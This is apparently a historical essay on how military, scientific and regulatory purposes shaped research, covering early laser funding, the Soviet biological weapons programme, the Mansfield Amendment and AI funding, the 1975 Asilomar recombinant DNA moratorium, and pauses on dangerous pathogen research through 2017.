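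*The Birth of the Laser* (Bromberg 1988) traces the American laser projects from 1957 to 1960. Early in 1957, a staff member of the Air Force's research office suggested to Townes and his colleagues that they extend the maser to shorter wavelengths. That September, Townes worked out that visible light might be easier than infrared. In July 1958 he applied to the same office for funding, listing spectroscopy and precise length measurement among the uses, and soon received it.

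Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student, had similar ideas and took them to a small company called TRG. In his notebook, he had listed uses from chemistry to radar and speculated about heating matter enough for nuclear fusion. TRG asked the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for $300,000. ARPA was interested in beam weapons, so it gave TRG $999,000 and made the project secret. Gould had no security clearance, which kept him from concentrating on lasers until the contract was declassified, according to the introduction to Bromberg's interview with him.

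Neither project built the first laser. Theodore Maiman built it in 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories, using company money and a ruby left over from maser experiments. By the end of the year there were five kinds of working laser, all from company laboratories. The laser probably would not have come much later without ARPA's contract. But Maiman had just designed a maser for the Army, and military demand had helped companies such as United Aircraft expand their electronics research. Bromberg stresses that scientific, commercial and military aims were mixed from the start, and that officials in the military funding offices were often loyal to their scientific disciplines.

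The armed services' purposes had more effect on laser research once the laser existed. Military funders had let researchers follow their own ideas when nobody knew whether a laser was possible, but they became more demanding when they could picture a weapon. In 1962 an Army general wrote that the laser might be the biggest breakthrough in weapons since the atomic bomb. *How the Military Responded to the Laser* (Seidel 1988) argues that a "cash and crash" approach and rivalry between the services shifted the emphasis from research to development too early.

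### Soviet biology plays the military card

Soviet biologists started from a much weaker position than American physicists. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin, and then Khrushchev, to suppress genetics in favour of his own theories, and he kept his power until the mid-1960s. Some geneticists survived by working in physics and chemistry institutes under false pretences. According to an essay in *The Point*, some physics institutes hired them as "radiation biologists", which gave them some of the protection that weapons work gave physicists. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s.

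Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist and Communist Party member, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Zilinskas thinks he concluded that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to promote its military benefits. Ovchinnikov could argue that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering for weapons. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the remark may be apocryphal.

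According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, Ovchinnikov made his case in a memorandum of 1970 or early 1971, reportedly modelled on a physicist's letter urging Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons. Zilinskas dates that letter to 1938, but fission was discovered only in the last weeks of that year, so Flerov's letter of 1942 seems a likelier model. Pasechnik never read the memorandum and heard about it from friends. The official documents remain classified, and most of what historians know comes from scientists who were not cleared to learn about high-level decisions. Still, nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate.

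Several of them also said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the programme as a way to gain power and direct money to scientists he favoured. He needed a willing customer, and the General Staff had the final say on new weapons. The idea's main supporter there was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme for many years. That programme had been stagnating, and one scientist who worked for it claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

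*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the approval of a massive expansion of the programme to the end of 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that carried out much of the new work. The Convention came into force in March 1975, and the Soviet programme violated it from then on. At its height the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

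The military purpose was more than a way to raise money, because the state also built factories that served no purpose except war and could have started producing weapons in quantity within a year of an order. Ovchinnikov may have made his military promise to rescue a science, and he may have hoped that some institutes would take the money and quietly do ordinary biology. But the promise had become a requirement on the science, much as Van Lente's theory of expectations predicts. Results came more slowly than the buildings, and according to Leitenberg, genetic engineering had still contributed nothing to the weapons in the stockpile in 1990.

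Biopreparat's public purpose did not guide its work in the same way. Its civilian status helped to hide a programme that the state had approved before it signed the Convention. The Convention did not stop Soviet research, but it gave the government a strong reason to disguise it. Other biologists had little chance of noticing the programme. The British draft of the Convention had included a ban on research and provisions for inspections, but the American and Soviet governments removed both when they negotiated the final text. Even the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 left biological warfare off their agenda. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, but Russian officials have since gone back to calling it defensive.

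### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Leitenberg calls the decision highly unusual and unanticipated, so the announcement probably did more than describe what officials already planned to do. The government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 in front of American and foreign journalists, and began converting weapons laboratories to cancer research.

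The best evidence that the United States kept its promise to end its offensive biological weapons programme comes from Soviet intelligence. According to Leitenberg, it never located such a programme between 1971 and 1992, despite having strong reasons to look. The promise required little sacrifice from a country with a large nuclear arsenal, but Nixon controlled the laboratories it covered, and journalists and foreign delegations could visit the sites.

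That openness did not convince Moscow. The Soviet health minister toured the former American facilities in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. At compulsory briefings, the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still doing offensive research. The FBI and the Army had been running a disinformation campaign against Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that an offensive programme was continuing in secret. Other parts of the government discovered this early in 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of the year. After interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the disinformation had not influenced the Soviet decision. If he is right, neither the American renunciation nor the disinformation much affected what the Soviet Union built.

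### The Mansfield Amendment

Also in 1969, Congress tried to control research through Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the defence authorisation act, which barred the armed forces from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". According to The Point, Mansfield hoped to starve the military of resources. The rule comes close to the test missing from the argument between Forman and Kevles, because it made the Pentagon decide which research to give up.

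Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check what the Pentagon had done. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, published in June 1970, reported that the Pentagon gave reviewers no common criteria. The Navy told its reviewers to separate projects that failed the relevance test from those whose titles or objectives could be revised to pass. An Army research office found that almost all its existing statements of relevance needed clarifying. Officials told GAO that with the right phrases nearly any research project could count as relevant to a military mission.

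The services and agencies reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, or 6.5 per cent. The Army disqualified 4.1 per cent of its projects and the Navy 8.8 per cent. The services cancelled only $2.2 million in planned spending, about 0.6 per cent of the year's budget for basic research. GAO pointed out that this figure understates the change, because most projects ran for years. A group of 72 disqualified Air Force projects had already received nearly $19 million, and many would probably have continued.

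Some decisions were hard to dispute. The Navy had studied how to prevent tooth decay for fourteen years, and decided that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. Other decisions depended on who was judging. The scientific officers closest to the work disqualified 5 of 200 Navy projects in general physics, but their superiors disqualified 47. The head of naval research wanted nuclear physics to concentrate on controlling fusion on earth instead of studying energy sources in the universe. Here a stated purpose changed what a funder supported, because a senior official took it seriously and had the power to act on it.

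Projects that the military dropped did not necessarily end. The National Science Foundation asked for a larger budget to take over the good ones. To the extent that it took them over, the amendment changed who paid for the research more than what the researchers did. According to The Point's essay, the amendment pushed military research strongly towards applications without shrinking it, and some generals welcomed the change because earlier studies had shown disappointing returns and they were already planning to concentrate on applications.

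### AI after 1969

ARPA disqualified none of its projects. Its director required each one to have at least one military application, and its officials thought a project's military function would be obvious from its description. GAO doubted this in several cases, including a nearly $9.6 million project to develop computer methods for behavioural science. ARPA was also the main funder of American AI research, so the first review under the amendment did not take that funding away. In the 1960s, ARPA had given large grants with few conditions to groups at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

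AI projects were also easy to describe as useful. A separate GAO review of Air Force basic research covers work on how computers might analyse ordinary language. This work would supposedly help with indexing, text compression and translation, which libraries and publishers could have used just as well.

ARPA became more demanding during the 1970s, wanting defined projects with deadlines. In 1971 it began a five-year programme on speech understanding with numerical targets, such as a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy met the targets in 1976, but the agency, by then renamed DARPA, did not fund the follow-up that researchers had expected. George Heilmeier, who became its director in 1975, pressed AI researchers to explain what their work would do for the armed forces.

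The Mansfield Amendment, which histories of AI often cite as the cause of this change, probably had little direct legal effect, because within a year Congress loosened the wording to require only a potential relationship to a military function. The amendment may still have led programme managers to expect questions about relevance. But they also had reason to be strict because AI had not delivered what its leaders had promised. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

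Britain offers a rough comparison, because it had no Mansfield Amendment and a civilian council paid for much of its AI research. The council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he wrote that AI had fallen far short of its promises. He stressed that methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. British support for AI then shrank to a few universities. Disappointment could evidently damage the field without any rule about military relevance. However, American officials also knew of Lighthill's report, so disappointment may have affected their decisions too. Separating its effect from the amendment's would require the proposals that ARPA turned down before and after 1969, with its reasons.

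Large-scale military funding for AI returned in 1983, when DARPA launched the Strategic Computing programme, partly in response to Japan's national project to build a new generation of computers. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million on the programme in its first five years. Each service got an application: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The programme also funded broad underlying research on chips, parallel computers, vision, speech and reasoning. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, cared most about this general research, while the agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications he could use to win support in Congress.

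The applications were therefore partly a sales pitch, but they still shaped the work. Engineers building the Army's vehicle had to get it to follow real roads in time for scheduled demonstrations, which left less room for general research on vision. The vehicle drove itself along roads near Denver, but it was far from anything the Army could use, and DARPA ended the project before the end of the decade. By 1993 DARPA had spent about a billion dollars on Strategic Computing. The programme never produced the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for, but its funding helped establish parallel computing, which had been only one of the means to that end.

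## The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the rules that followed

In July 1974, the year the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, eleven American biologists publicly asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material cut from different organisms. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies the foreign genes every time it divides and may start making the proteins they encode.

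Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. The biologists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape, settle in people and spread cancer, or that a harmless strain might acquire a toxin or antibiotic resistance. Nobody had seen any of this happen, but many newcomers to the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs, and researchers commonly drew up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged pipette.

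### From one experiment to a public request

In 1971 Paul Berg was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the hybrid would multiply inside *E. coli*. She described the idea on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and one of her teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg was outraged at first but consulted friends and colleagues and called the experiment off. He was willing to take the risk himself but did not think he could take it on behalf of the people working around him.

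At that stage few other laboratories could have done the experiment, which required six different enzymes. In 1972 Mertz found that a newly isolated enzyme left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, so that any two pieces cut with it would join. She thought this made the technique simple enough for a bright high school student. At the Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that copy themselves. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to examine the hazards, and to publish the letter.

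The Academy turned to Berg, who met six other scientists at MIT for a day in April 1974. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, gives the contents of the statement that followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, for much of the controversy. The group, which had grown to eleven signers, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

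- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strains did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA

The signers asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also wanted NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting in early 1975. According to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), the list of deferred experiments was short partly because the signers thought a longer one would be harder for others to accept.

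### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries met at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

On the second day a working group proposed detailed restrictions on plasmid experiments. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the July statement but now called for ending the moratorium without such restrictions. Maxine Singer of NIH, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, asked whether anyone in the room believed that the work carried no hazard. Brenner also promoted "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. This gave the scientists a way to resume work without claiming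 that it was safe.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what negligence and strict liability could mean for a scientist whose organism hurt somebody, and remarked that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over scientists' experiments. Fredrickson thinks the session made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement. They had decided against a vote because they expected to lose, but Brenner forced one the next morning. An overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the statement as a whole.

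### Federal guidelines and a city ordinance

The next day NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest a level of physical and a level of biological containment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes both sets of levels. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. The biological levels ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. An EK2 strain had to be so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required feeding the strain to animals to confirm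 its safety.

On the evening that NIH announced the guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on whether the city should allow the research. The city council imposed a temporary ban and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and heard scientists argue both sides. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that allowed the work but went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Issues in Science and Technology lists similar local efforts in six other places, from Princeton to San Diego, and argues that scientists' self-policing was a small part of how the country came to govern the technology. The National Library of Medicine history leaves this out and states that none of the proposed federal, state or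 local controls became law.

Congress passed none of the sixteen bills on recombinant DNA that its members introduced within a few years, though in early 1977 most people involved expected one to pass.

NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. By then even Singer was complaining that the advisory committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. The 1976 guidelines lacked a clear procedure for revising them, so any proposal to loosen them could look like an attempt to break them. In late 1978 NIH added members from outside science to the committee. NIH relaxed the guidelines quickly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 little oversight remained, and local institutions handled most of it. Supporters of turning the guidelines into a voluntary code included some of Asilomar's organisers.

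### Who complied

Histories commonly say that every scientist observed the moratorium. Grace does too, citing a 1995 article by Berg and Singer, who had organised the moratorium and had reason to remember it favourably. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a presidential bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan claims only that no violations are known from the voluntary period. Nobody was inspecting laboratories in 1974, so a discreet violation could have gone unnoticed. But the field was small and competitive, and a scientist who had done one of the deferred experiments could hardly have claimed credit for the result.

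The microbiologist Roy Curtiss's response is better evidence that the request changed what scientists did. A month after the statement appeared, he sent a 16-page memorandum to the signers and hundreds of other biologists. He was already making new plasmids of the first kind, and in the memorandum he pledged to stop and not to start on the second kind.

The NIH guidelines that replaced the moratorium bound only researchers who took federal money, but companies followed them too. Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the advisory committee, and Berg told Grace that industry followed the guidelines more closely than almost any university. He thought companies had more to lose, because people near their plants might picket them or close them down. Companies could also afford better facilities.

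The best-known breach came during a race to clone the gene for insulin. In January 1977 the advisory committee approved a plasmid called pBR322, made at UCSF, but nobody could use it until the NIH director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher at UCSF who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval second-hand by telephone and started work. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for growth hormone. Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. On 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head had spoken to NIH's deputy director, and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

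The replacement was technically worse and less safe than pBR322, which NIH certified that July. The laboratory's directors announced the insulin gene at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach. The breach became public only when the journalist Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science* at the end of September, and a Senate hearing followed. Investigations by the university and NIH led to no further action. In a later patent case, a federal judge questioned both investigations' findings, and the university appealed. According to Cook-Deegan, nobody in that case disputed that the breach began as a mistake, but they disagreed about what the laboratory did after discovering it.

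The other known violation was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He also broke the rules that protect human research subjects, which was the more serious offence. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Charles Thomas of Harvard openly called the dangers "imaginary". Environmentalists found that he had no agreement on file with NIH, but investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout.

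### Why did they comply?

In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) attribute what they call four decades of successful self-regulation to scientists' concern for public health and willingness to pause exciting experiments. The order of events supports this view. Berg gave up his experiment in 1971, when no official had asked him to and hardly anyone outside the field knew about it. Mertz, who lost a thesis project, recalled thinking that even a minute chance of creating something that killed a million people was too much responsibility for her. The scientists who signed the 1974 call for a moratorium had no power to enforce it, yet people who disagreed with them apparently waited too.

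Other historians and participants emphasize federal funding and the threat of regulation. The federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, so a scientist who ignored its guidelines could lose the means to do any research. Scientists could foresee this in 1974. On the day of the signers' press conference, the NIH director promised prompt action on their recommendations. At Asilomar, Brenner repeatedly warned that the government would step in if the scientists did nothing. Boyer later said the meeting had seemed to him a self-serving attempt to avoid regulation. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, also thinks most participants accepted rules because they expected harsher ones from the federal government.

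Funding does not explain how the companies behaved, though. Cook-Deegan's paper also covers research on human fetuses and in vitro fertilisation, from which the United States withheld federal money for most of the same period. That research moved to private clinics, and the government lost its ability to influence or even monitor it. Fear of local opposition, legislation and lawsuits probably helped to prevent something similar with recombinant DNA. It also mattered that many scientists believed the hazard might be real, whereas many researchers did not share the moral objection to fetal research.

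A more critical reading is that the organisers protected their field by choosing which dangers to discuss. Several experts who wanted to do the research were among those who decided how dangerous it was. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, the two uses that most troubled people outside the profession. The historian Charles Weiner said that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who took part, said in 1975 that the meeting had not explicitly considered the wider social or ethical implications (reported in Inf'OGM, 2025). The activist group Science for the People asked in an open letter for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

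Two facts that few participants knew make this reading more persuasive. Members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. A few weeks before the conference, Berg had also been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on a central technique of genetic engineering. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

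The organisers say they could not have reached agreement on anything broader. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the conference had worked because it kept to scientific questions, and that a similar approach had failed or would fail for stem cells, where people disagree about religion and values. They also said that scientists had no special standing to decide moral questions for everyone else and felt they had no control over germ warfare. Still, one working group called for a treaty against military use of altered microbes, and Baltimore wrote to the government's arms control agency after the conference to ask whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered them. But the rules left out human genetic engineering and weapons, so even full compliance would not have limited either.

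Conscience and peer pressure seem the best explanation for why scientists observed the moratorium in the months before Asilomar, when there were no rules to enforce. From February 1975, their influence is hard to separate from that of NIH funding, and from 1976 also from that of city councils and Congress.

### What the pause changed

Some scientists would clearly have done the deferred experiments without the moratorium, since Berg had planned one and Curtiss was already making plasmids of the kind the signers wanted scientists to stop making. The moratorium lasted only seven months. The rules that followed delayed scientists for longer, and Watson remembered waiting a couple of years before he could do what he wanted. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together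 set research back by two or three years at most. Walters admired the committee and gives no calculation, so this is an informed guess. It covers the federal rules as well as the voluntary pause, which must account for a much smaller share of the delay.

Scientists complied reasonably well even when it held back their research. During the moratorium nobody knew how long the wait would be, and scientists who thought the fears absurd were losing time on the most promising technique in their field. The insulin race was a harder test, and two researchers in one leading department broke the rules without at first realising it. By then, though, anyone who broke them risked losing grants. Cook-Deegan suspects there would have been more breaches if the guidelines had been stricter or less flexible, because the risks came to look speculative as the rewards grew.

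Some of the restricted work moved abroad. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to England to try to make bacteria produce human insulin, which American rules barred them from doing at home, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978). The attempt failed because a trace of rat DNA had got into the human material. There is no comparable case from the moratorium itself, probably because the signers had addressed scientists in every country and the leading European laboratories took part. The Soviet weapons programme went ahead, but the state had approved its expansion in 1971, so it was not taking up work that the Americans had dropped.

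It is doubtful that the moratorium and the rules made the world safer. Grace concludes that the dangers the scientists feared were "close to non-existent", and researchers have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented harm to public health. The pause could still be justified, because even a small chance of a catastrophe can be reason enough to wait. Berg said that the signers thought there was probably little or no risk but could not say it was zero. The case is therefore evidence that a norm can stop research, but not that it can prevent a disaster.

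Grace also considers what would have happened if the organisms had been dangerous. The benefit of better procedures would then depend on how bad a single escape would be. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. The procedures halve the harm if the organism causes a stomach ache, but if one escape would devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. The weakened bacteria were also less safe than their designers believed. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and colleagues had tested strains of this kind and found that they could survive by feeding on the contents of broken wild *E. coli*.

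If the danger had been real, the scientists would have had to give up far more than they did, perhaps whole lines of research for good. Grace doubts that they would have done so because of a moderate but unproven risk. Many wanted to get back to work, some thought nobody should ever restrict science, and several leading participants noticed that people tended to consider other laboratories' experiments risky and their own safe. Pollack, whose telephone call had started it all, thought he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

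As a side effect, newcomers to the field had to learn how to handle microbes properly. This was the clearest safety benefit, and it would have been worth doing even if recombinant DNA had never been invented.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference and discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited social scientists, policymakers, activists and members of Indigenous communities. The agenda included biological weapons, AI, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and synthetic cells, including mirror bacteria.

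The participants reached no single conclusion about these subjects or about the model of 1975. Over the next three months they drafted "entreaties", so named so that people could sign without agreeing to every detail. They published 27, each supported by at least a tenth of the attendees. Cobb, who took part, points out that the second meeting had too many aims to settle with a vote, as the first could with its one limited aim. The participants hardly discussed human genetic engineering or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the agenda was much wider than the first meeting's and the organisers had wanted to cover the virus experiments.

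During the meeting, civil society groups issued an open statement questioning the democratic legitimacy of any proposals the participants might make. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) summarized their position as a demand that scientists not be allowed to regulate themselves.

One working group discussed Evo 2, a recent AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had voluntarily left out sequences from viruses known to infect humans, but within a month of the model's publication, a user had added them back and posted the altered model online. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) concludes that such precautions are bound to fail without shared, enforceable norms.

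Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards. Berg had told Grace much the same ten years earlier. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus like that of 1975 would be harder to reach now, because the field has more scientists, fiercer competition and stronger commercial pressure.

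## Codes of conduct and funding pauses in dangerous pathogen research

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 left the question of biological weapons to governments. Governments began asking biologists for help in the autumn of 2001, after the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States. Since then, academies have written codes of conduct for life scientists, funders have refused to fund certain experiments, and companies that make DNA to order have screened their customers' orders. Only the funders and the companies can stop a scientist who disagrees with the rules.

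### What the codes ask, and who knew about them

In November 2001 President George W. Bush proposed a code of ethics for bioscientists that would have "universal recognition". Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later agreed to discuss codes at their 2005 meeting. The United States had meanwhile withdrawn from efforts to add verification procedures to the Convention, as Rappert (2003) recounts in *Coding Ethical Behaviour*. Codes were therefore one of the few subjects members could still agree to discuss.

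Two published experiments added to the alarm. Australian researchers had unintentionally made a mouse virus much deadlier, and an American team had built poliovirus from DNA bought by mail order. Neither team meant harm or broke the Convention, whose prohibitions depend largely on what research is for. A code of conduct might guide well-meaning scientists whose work the treaty did not prohibit.

Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, pointed out that bioscientists had joined secret weapons programmes in Iraq, South Africa and the Soviet Union out of patriotism, professionalism or a wish for profit. A code without enforcement would be unlikely to deter such people, he argued, and scientists who already behaved well would not need one. Supporters replied that codes could make scientists aware of the danger and give them a standard by which to condemn a colleague. Rappert complained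 that hardly anyone had specified which of these purposes a code was meant to serve. He also expected a list of specific prohibitions to meet more opposition than a statement of principles.

The codes that followed have mostly been statements of principle. The Dutch academy of sciences published one in 2007 that asks researchers and funders to look for dual-use risks when they write or assess grant applications, and again during the work. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 came from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a worldwide network of science academies. They set out ten principles for institutions to build into their own codes. Under these principles, scientists should, among other things, obey the law, manage risks throughout a project, consider possible misuse when they publish, and train others to do the same. The guidelines don't name any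 experiment that scientists should refuse to do and carry no penalties.

From 2004 Rappert and Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford held seminars with hundreds of life scientists in Britain, and later with many more abroad. Many participants were unfamiliar with the Convention, the treaty behind the codes, and few had considered whether their own work could help someone make a weapon. But in a survey published by the US National Research Council in 2009, about 15 per cent of the life scientists who answered said they had changed something about their work because of dual-use concerns, such as avoiding a project or a collaboration. Most of the people invited did not respond, though, and those who did were probably more worried than the rest. Most of those who changed their behaviour did so without a code requiring it.

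There is no well-documented case of a life scientist abandoning an experiment because of a code, so most would probably have done the same research without one. Researchers who tested a computing code of ethics on software developers also found no detectable effect on their decisions. Codes can hardly have displaced research to other places if nobody has given any up. It is harder to judge whether scientists would follow a code that required them to sacrifice much, because codes have usually required so little, but a dispute that began in 2011 came close to testing this.

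### The bird-flu papers and the researchers' pause

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, and NIH had paid for their work. Critics feared that a lab accident, or someone recreating the virus to do harm, could start a pandemic.

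The National Research Council's Fink Report had already listed increasing a pathogen's transmissibility in 2004 as one of seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before anyone carried them out. The Dutch code, by then four years old, asked people to look for dual-use risks at the start, though it did not forbid Fouchier's experiment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government on such research, considered the work only after both groups had finished and written it up.

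In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It could not compel them to do so, but the journals held the papers back during the debate. The Dutch government, which did have legal power, required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his final manuscript to *Science*. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government granted the licence in April, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. The board, the journals and the Dutch government had delayed publication by some months but had not affected the research the papers described.

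On 20 January 2012, about 40 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. They later extended the pause to January 2013. Other research on H5N1, including surveillance and vaccine work, continued during the pause. When it ended, scientists in countries that had already settled their rules could start again at once, while those who depended on American money had agreed to wait for new American rules. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes those rules, which came out a month later and covered work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins.

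The pause probably changed what its signers did, since the two leading groups had active programmes and good reason to continue. It also lasted about six times as long as they first promised, although each extra month delayed their work. Few laboratories could do such experiments, and the leading ones had signed, so there was little scope for others to take up the work. In these respects the pause resembled the 1974 moratorium. But hostile publicity and the prospect of government rules gave the signers other reasons to wait, and they decided for themselves when to end the pause.

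### The American funding pause, 2014–2017

In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax and H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Baskin and colleagues reject the conclusion that scientists cannot regulate themselves, though they list the pause among recent events that seem to suggest it.

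NIH identified 21 projects that fell under the pause. Over the next three years it made exceptions for 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 already had grants, so most of that work would probably have continued without the pause. The government also asked privately funded researchers to stop, but they could refuse.

Much also depended on how officials interpreted the definition. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments it was funding, which were carried out with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The decision became notorious after the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan.

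The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, set up a committee to review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them. NIH chose which proposals to send, and by 2022 the committee had reviewed three. It approved the first two, from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, without an announcement. The public learned of the approvals when *Science* reported them in 2019.

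Three projects in about five years might mean that researchers had stopped proposing dangerous experiments, or that few proposals met the definition. NSABB (2023) thought the policy could overlook some research that might produce a pandemic pathogen, and found that it gave scientists and institutions too little responsibility for identifying such work. In 2022 NIH rebuked Boston University for altering the COVID virus without asking the government's permission. The university said NIH had not paid for the experiment. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) explains that the altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original strain, but that the dispute exposed weaknesses in oversight.

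### From review to prohibition, 2024–2026

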